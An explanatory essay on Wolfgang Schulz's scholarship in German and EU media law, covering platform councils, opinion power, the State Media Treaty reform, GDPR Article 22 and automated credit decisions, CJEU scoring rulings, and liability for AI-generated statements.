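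The effect so far is also in some doubt. D64 (2026), a German association that campaigns on digital policy, told the Federal Constitutional Court in February 2026 that moderation by the large platforms still gave free expression too little weight. It also complained of "shadowbanning", in which a platform quietly reduces a user's reach, because users can hardly prove it. Users who cannot tell that they have been restricted will struggle to invoke a right to proportionate treatment.

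### Would a council help?

Platform councils are meant to give outsiders a regular say in a platform's rules or how it applies them. Kettemann and Schulz edited a volume on them in 2023. A council might consist of experts, delegates from social groups or randomly chosen users, and might advise the company or overrule it. Germany's public broadcasters have long had councils with members from churches, trade unions and other groups. Meta's Oversight Board is a more limited version, since its rulings on individual posts bind the company but its recommendations on general policy do not.

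Choosing the council's members is difficult. A broadcaster serves one country, where people can at least argue about which groups deserve a seat. Nobody has a comparable list of groups for a platform's billions of users, who disagree about blasphemy, nudity and insult. If the company chooses the members, the council has the same problem that Kettemann and Schulz found in Facebook's consultations, and it may make the rules look more legitimate without changing them. National councils would be easier to fill, but a platform with one set of rules worldwide could not follow all of them.

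Councils can also lack power. The Oversight Board could criticise the changes of January 2025 but not reverse them. A council able to reverse such changes would probably need a statute to guarantee its powers, which would bring the idea close to the regulated self-regulation that Schulz and Held described in 2002.

### Opinion power, a concept from television

A post can comply with every rule and still reach almost nobody if the platform's software ranks it low. German media law has a concept for this kind of influence, although legislators developed it for television.

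Opinion power (Meinungsmacht) is the ability to influence how the public forms its views. The Federal Constitutional Court requires legislators to prevent any one company from gaining a dominant share of it, because such dominance is hard to undo. A private company may therefore run as many television channels as it likes until it acquires "prevailing opinion power", which the law presumes at an annual audience share of 30 per cent. The threshold falls to 25 per cent if the company also dominates a related media market, or if all its media activities together give it the influence of a broadcaster with a 30 per cent share. A commission called the KEK makes the assessment.

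The KEK's best-known case shows how awkward the calculation can be. In 2006 it objected to the takeover of the television group ProSiebenSat.1 by Axel Springer, the publisher of the tabloid *Bild*. The group had about 22 per cent of the audience. The KEK counted Springer's newspapers and other media as an equivalent share of the television audience and arrived at a combined share of more than 42 per cent. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that the decision had been unlawful.

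Schulz took up the concept in a 2017 article on the control of prevailing opinion power, subtitled as a "deconstruction" of a key term in media law. The Springer case points to one weakness, since there is no agreed way to convert newspaper readers into an equivalent number of viewers. Audience share also measures only how many people a broadcaster reaches, not how far it changes their minds, which depends on the subject, what they already believe and what else they see.

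The other weakness, which is more serious for platforms, is that the thresholds start from television. A company without a television channel cannot reach them, however many people get their news through its service. Yet MOM Deutschland (2025), a survey of media ownership, quotes the Federal Constitutional Court as saying that the platform economy encourages concentration among those who produce, distribute and pass on content.

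### Why a feed is not a front page

Classifying platforms as broadcasters would not solve this, because algorithmic curation (the automated selection and ranking of what each user sees) works differently from editing. Schulz and Dankert examined the power of information intermediaries in a 2016 study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation.

A newspaper editor reads the articles, decides which matter and prints the same front page for everybody. Readers can see the choice and criticise it. A social network's software predicts what each user will click on, watch or answer, and builds them a personal page from posts that perhaps no employee has read. That page also depends on whom the user follows, what they did recently and how publishers write headlines to suit the software. So a network can reach a huge audience without having an editorial line, and its operator may not know in advance which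 opinions a change to the ranking will favour.

The operator still has power. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers at Twitter had greatly increased the reach of Elon Musk's posts after one drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. An owner can promote an opinion, and users would struggle to notice because they have no common front page to compare.

In a 2018 statement on the draft of a new media treaty, Schulz and Dreyer argued that legislators should proceed carefully because nobody yet fully understood what the newer services did for public debate. Hans-Bredow-Institut (2018), reporting on the statement, called for a closer look at the function and potential influence of each type of service.

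### The State Media Treaty of 2020

The German states, which are responsible for media law, adopted the treaty anyway, and it took effect in November 2020. In *Media Regulation*, König and Krück list smart TVs, app stores, social media, search engines and voice assistants among the services it covers. For search engines and social networks with more than a million monthly users in Germany, the treaty mostly regulates how they rank content and does not limit their size.

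The first duty is transparency. An intermediary must explain in plain language which criteria determine whether content appears at all, and which main criteria govern its selection and presentation. It must also say how it weights them and give information about how its algorithms work.

The second duty bars intermediaries from discriminating against journalism when they have a particularly strong influence on whether people find it. An intermediary may not systematically depart, without an objective reason, from its published criteria to help or harm a particular outlet. The criteria also may not systematically and unfairly obstruct an outlet. Normally only the affected outlet can complain, but the state media authorities can act on their own in obvious cases.

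In 2021 the authorities found that Google had broken this rule by giving a health portal run by the federal government prominent boxes in its search results, ahead of commercial health sites. The breach was easy to spot because anybody could search for an illness and see the box. A breach is much harder to prove for a newspaper whose traffic falls after a change to a feed, because it has to show that the platform departed from criteria that may be vague, using data that only the platform holds. The treaty also allows a platform to favour sensational content, provided it treats all outlets alike.

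### The planned reform

The states now want to go further. In its decision *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025), the Rundfunkkommission, where the states coordinate media policy, announced new tools to make journalism easier to find and a concentration law that would extend to companies controlling access to content. Meese (2025) explains in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* that the first part of the reform mainly adapts German law to EU rules, while the second contains the new measures on diversity of opinion.

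According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), a draft of this second part would require at least one in five recommendations in people's feeds to lead to an outlet with "public value" status. Users could turn this quota off. The media authorities would grant public value status based on what an outlet spends on areas such as news, regional reporting and editorial staff. Public broadcasters and the private channels RTL and Sat.1 would get it automatically. Platforms would also have to allow free links to journalistic sites and could not rank a post lower for containing one.

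In November, Schulz, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) commented on this draft in *Stellungnahme zum Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2*. The quota is a bold measure by the standard Schulz and Dreyer set in 2018. It assumes that people who see more public-value items will be better informed, though they may scroll past them. The argument for the ban on penalising links is simpler. A platform that hides posts linking to an outlet deprives it of readers and income.

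Media lawyers have disagreed over parts of the quota. Jan Christopher Kalbhenn welcomed it and wanted the states to try it out. Jörg Frederik Ferreau objected to automatic status because a public channel devoted to entertainment would qualify without meeting the criteria that others must meet. Both thought the authorities must ignore an outlet's politics. The draft would also let the authorities withdraw the status for serious and lasting breaches of journalistic standards, and ignoring politics will be harder in those decisions than when counting reporters.

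According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), the draft would also reduce the KEK and the KJM, the expert commissions for media concentration and the protection of minors, to an advisory role and transfer their decisions to the heads of the state media authorities. Menschen Machen Medien's *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026) reports that the plans allow for separating parts of the large platforms' businesses, so that the platforms would have to open advertising sales or the distribution of content to other companies.

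EU law may block some of this. In May, the digital industry association BVDW argued in its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (2026) that many of the ideas break EU law or exceed the states' powers. Schulz similarly objected to the NetzDG on the grounds that a country may not impose general rules on services established elsewhere in the EU. In an opinion published by die medienanstalten, the joint organisation of the media authorities, the lawyers Busch and Oster reply that this principle does not cover measures to ensure pluralism. The E-Commerce Directive has an exception for defending pluralism, but a court would still have to decide whether it covers a quota in a feed and whether the DSA's rules on recommendation systems allow such a quota.

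Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) reports that the heads of the state governments approved the draft of the first part of the reform in June 2026. They intend to sign it by January 2027, and it should take effect in August 2027. The second part was still a consultation draft in mid-November, and the states had not agreed on the exact quota or on whether newspapers that follow the Press Council's code should qualify automatically. Once the states agree on a text, all sixteen state parliaments will have to approve it. On 20 November, Bitkom (2026), another digital industry association, called an update of the media treaty overdue.

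## How far does Schulz think European law governs automated decisions and AI?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR became applicable, Schulz and Stephan Dreyer examined what the regulation would do about such systems in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They concluded in *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* that it would protect individuals to some extent but do little for groups or for society as a whole. The English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making*, appeared in January 2019.

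### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dreyer and Schulz read this as a ban because the rest of the article lists exceptions to it. A 1995 EU directive contained a similar rule, but it hardly mattered in practice.

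The ban applies only if the software uses personal data, no human is involved in the decision, and the consequences are serious enough. The second condition leaves the largest gap. If software only recommends a result and a person decides, neither Article 22 nor the special duties to explain the system apply. Dreyer and Schulz insisted that this person must be genuinely free to reject the recommendation, so a formal signature is not enough. But they doubted that the rule could cover every case in which people follow a recommendation without questioning it.

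They also pointed out that the test of seriousness applies to one decision at a time. If many profiling systems each slightly disadvantage someone, the total harm may be considerable even though no single decision is serious enough to count.

Even a fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Germany has authorised such decisions for certain insurance claims. Dreyer and Schulz expected companies to rely mostly on consent, which is weak protection when every provider uses similar software and the customer has no alternative. They also distrusted the contract exception, because the stronger party usually drafts the contract and can write the need for automation into it.

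### An online loan application

Suppose a bank's software uses personal data to refuse an online application for an 8,000-euro loan, and no employee looks at the case. On Dreyer and Schulz's reading, the refusal has no legal effect, because nobody is entitled to a loan. But it can affect the applicant significantly, so Article 22 applies. The bank will then argue that it needs automation to conclude the contract, or that the applicant consented.

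Even if the bank is right, it must tell the applicant about the automated decision before collecting the data, and give meaningful information about "the logic involved". After the refusal, the applicant can ask for that information again. Dreyer and Schulz thought that this second answer must explain how the model works and how much each factor counted in the applicant's case, but that the bank does not have to justify the weights it chose. This still went beyond earlier German law. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had held that people could see the data behind a credit score but not how the score was calculated.

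The applicant can also state a point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. The reviewer needs real discretion and has to know which factors led to the refusal. Some lawyers wanted to reserve this review for unusual cases, but Dreyer and Schulz pointed out that applicants who know little about the system will struggle to show that their case is unusual. The applicant is entitled only to a new decision, which may well be another refusal.

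They also expected little from information alone. An applicant has to notice it, understand it, see why it matters and then act on it, and people often fail at one of these steps. The law requires explanations that an average person can follow, which limits how detailed they can be.

### Discrimination that no single applicant can see

Suppose the bank's software deducts points for a short history at the current address. The bank receives 1,000 applications from recent immigrants and 1,000 from other people with similar incomes, and refuses 300 of the first group and 150 of the second. Every refused applicant can learn that a short address history lowered the score. That explanation is accurate, but applicants cannot tell from it that the bank refuses recent immigrants twice as often as the other group. If human reviewers then overturn ten of the immigrants' refusals, the refusal rate for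 immigrants falls only from 30 to 29 per cent.

Dreyer and Schulz identified the GDPR's focus on individuals as its central weakness. It gives each person information about one decision, but somebody has to compare many decisions to find discrimination against a group. Their English summary in Völkerrechtsblog, *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019), is subtitled "Safeguarding individual rights, but forgetting society". German law prohibited credit scores based exclusively on address data, but that rule did not stop a lender from using addresses together with other data.

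Dreyer and Schulz also worried about monocultures. If most lenders use the same scoring method, one bad score can shut a person out of the whole market. A rule that lenders may use only recognised mathematical methods could make this worse by discouraging alternatives.

Data-protection authorities can investigate more thoroughly than applicants can, because they may enter a company's premises, inspect its systems and demand internal documents. Dreyer and Schulz thought an authority could discover group discrimination this way, because a biased system violates the rights of many individuals at once. They wanted the authorities to require impact assessments even for software that only prepares human decisions. In these assessments, a company examines a system's risks before using it. They also suggested that industry codes of conduct could provide for outside evaluation. But the authorities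 were short of capacity, and they could not order changes for the sake of society when no individual's rights were at stake.

For that reason Dreyer and Schulz also looked outside data protection. Independent experts could examine the data and source code "in camera" (under a duty of secrecy). This would protect trade secrets, but the public would learn about the results only indirectly. Researchers could also test a system from outside by submitting large numbers of invented applications and comparing the answers. In the example above, they could change only the address history and see how often the result changed. Companies would have to provide a technical interface for such tests, and the tests would need funding.

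Consumer associations and competitors could also go to court, which might be quicker than waiting for a regulator. An association that sees only a few cases has trouble proving a pattern, so Dreyer and Schulz saw an advantage in collective actions on behalf of many people. German competition law had no such action in 2018. Since October 2023, German consumer associations can sue companies for redress on behalf of groups of consumers, including over data-protection violations, but they still need enough evidence to bring a case.

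The Council of Europe committee that Schulz chaired addressed the same problem in its study on algorithms and human rights, for which Ben Wagner was rapporteur. The study covered rights that data protection reaches only indirectly, including fair trials, free elections and protection from discrimination. It recommended human-rights impact assessments and held that public authorities remain responsible for decisions they base on algorithms. Dreyer and Schulz's proposals are more legally detailed, but the Council of Europe's approach is broader because it does not depend on whether anyone has processed personal data.

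### What the Court of Justice changed

Dreyer and Schulz read Article 22 too narrowly on one important point. They wrote that the article does not cover a system if someone other than the system's user processes the data. That would exclude much of German credit scoring, where an agency calculates the score and a bank uses it.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete some that was allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

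The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that this left the applicant without protection. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and so owed no explanation under Article 22, while the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court said that lenders relied heavily on the score and almost always refused a loan if it was too low (discussed in Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says that such scoring is prohibited in principle. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law contained a valid exception.

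The ruling brings more systems under Article 22 than Dreyer and Schulz expected, including some that formally only prepare a decision. It also supports their view that human involvement must be real. Their warning about the exceptions still holds, because an agency or bank that can rely on an exception may continue to automate its decisions.

The second ruling, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, came in February 2025 and concerned the explanation owed to a person subject to an automated decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* recounts that a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how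 far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not.

This is close to what Dreyer and Schulz had proposed. They also thought that a mathematical description would be precise but useless to most people. Where a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests. This requirement resembles their in camera procedure, but it is meant to settle one person's request. It does not give outside experts access to thousands of decisions, so it would not uncover the discrimination in the loan example.

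In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Dreyer and Schulz had wanted a stricter test that required the company to show a specific need for automation, not just a shared wish for a quick contract. The proposal would weaken that test but keep the right to human intervention, so the quality of the human review would matter more.

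### Who decides at the bank?

Dreyer and Schulz argued that a person's influence on an automated process depends on much more than data-protection law. For example, an employee who will be blamed for overruling the software has good reason to follow it. They called for research into how the whole process is designed, and Schulz later led a project on the subject. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's plan for four case studies, funded by the Stiftung Mercator.

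The first concerned consumer loans of up to about one million euros in Germany. Schulz wrote the resulting conference paper, *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025), with Theresa Züger, Philipp Mahlow, Daniel Pothmann, Katharina Mosene, Fabian Burmeister and Matthias Kettemann. The researchers started with published material, then held a discussion with 13 experts and finally conducted 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin. After each round, the researchers revised a model of the people, systems and decisions involved in a loan.

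They found that banks combine their own data with an outside credit score, and that software rates the result green, yellow or red. Staff should generally approve a green application and refuse a red one. A risk analyst reviews yellow applications and can decide largely independently of the system. Staff may also bypass the software if a case does not fit its forms.

One adviser described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as an applicant without income. Züger and colleagues call the power to take such cases out of the automated process a "special case handling role" and propose adding it to the existing list of functions that humans perform in automated systems.

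Human judgment did not always help the applicant. In another account, colleagues wanted to turn away a sound business customer because the bank had once lost money in the same sector. Bonuses matter too, since an employee rewarded for loan volume will probably take more risks than one rewarded for accurate forecasts. Some staff who worked closely with the system called it AI, although it followed fairly simple rules that management had set.

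Züger and colleagues recommend explaining the whole process to employees and applicants, letting software pass uncertain cases to a human, and allowing exceptions to automation. The yellow light is their main example of good design, but it only helps applicants whose cases the software marks as uncertain. According to HIIG's own description of the lending process, clear cases lead to immediate approval or rejection. An applicant whom the software wrongly treats as a clear rejection gets a red light and has to rely on an adviser noticing the mistake.

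The interviews cannot show how often that happens. Züger and colleagues did not analyse a set of loan decisions or compare human review with full automation. One bank expert told them that "people make the decisions", but after the SCHUFA ruling a bank also has a legal reason to say so. The number of red lights that staff overrule would be better evidence.

*Second Opinions*, a study of the American lender LendingClub, comes closer to measuring the effect of human review. The company randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person, and those borrowers paid significantly higher interest than others with identical visible credit profiles. The human adjustments also predicted defaults better than the algorithm alone, so the reviewers had apparently noticed real risks. Human involvement can therefore make lending more accurate and still leave many borrowers worse off, which fits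 poorly with a law that offers it mainly to protect the individual.

### When software produces the statement

Software can also harm people through the content it generates about them. In *Freedom of Expression in the Age of AI* (2026), Schulz and Moritz Wiechert analyse the first German rulings on automatically generated content, from search suggestions to the output of language models. They find that courts interpret such content by the ordinary standards of speech law, but that liability is shifting from the statement itself to the operator's role in making it possible. The operator also has duties to keep the system safe and under control.

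The Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling on Google's autocomplete illustrates this. Google's search box had completed an entrepreneur's name with the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". The court asked how an ordinary user would understand the suggestions and concluded that they implied a factual connection. If the connection was false, the suggestions violated the entrepreneur's personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and private life under German law. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it became liable if it learned of a violation and failed to prevent it from recurring.

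The regional court in Kiel was stricter in 2024. Software on a business information website had matched a notice to the wrong company and reported that this company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the operator directly responsible, even though it had not written the sentence, because it had deliberately used software to publish such reports. This decision comes closer than the autocomplete ruling to imposing liability for the statement itself.

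Both approaches avoid the question of whether the software has said anything. Schulz and Wiechert think the rulings implicitly treat technical systems as able to communicate, and ask whether concepts such as opinion, expression and endorsement are still adequate.

If a chatbot writes that a restaurant poisoned a customer, a court can ask how readers understand the sentence and whether it is true, much as it would with a newspaper. The case is harder if the chatbot calls the restaurant the worst in Hamburg. The law protects opinions more strongly than factual claims because people are entitled to take a position, even an unfair one, but the chatbot holds no position. One could attribute the opinion to the company that runs the chatbot, although nobody there may have heard of the restaurant. It makes more sense to attribute it to a user who has published the sentence as a review, because that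 user has adopted it.

The doctrine of endorsement causes a similar difficulty. It makes people liable for adopting somebody else's statement as their own, which requires a statement by somebody else. Courts could avoid much of this difficulty by asking only what readers understand and what the operator could have prevented. That works fairly well for false statements of fact, but it does not settle whether a harsh machine-written judgment deserves the protection of a human opinion, or whose freedom a court restricts by banning it.

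### The AI Act and communicative AI

Schulz is pursuing these questions in a project from 2025 to 2028. According to Leibniz-HBI's *The Juridification of Communicative Artificial Intelligence*, it examines the law on chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and on social bots, which are automated accounts on networks such as X and Facebook. It focuses on German law and compares it with British, Austrian and American law. *Law*, a description of the project by its funder, the DFG, lists "personhood", "opinion" and "expression" among the concepts the project will reconstruct.

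Both descriptions include the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. They treat the Act as a subject of study and do not assess it, so they do not show whether Schulz supports or criticizes it.

The AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires that humans can effectively oversee them. But its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which is how Züger and colleagues describe the banks' traffic lights in the lending study. Such a system could fall outside the Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

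The Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It does not set out who must compensate a restaurant owner for a false accusation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so that question is still largely one for national courts.
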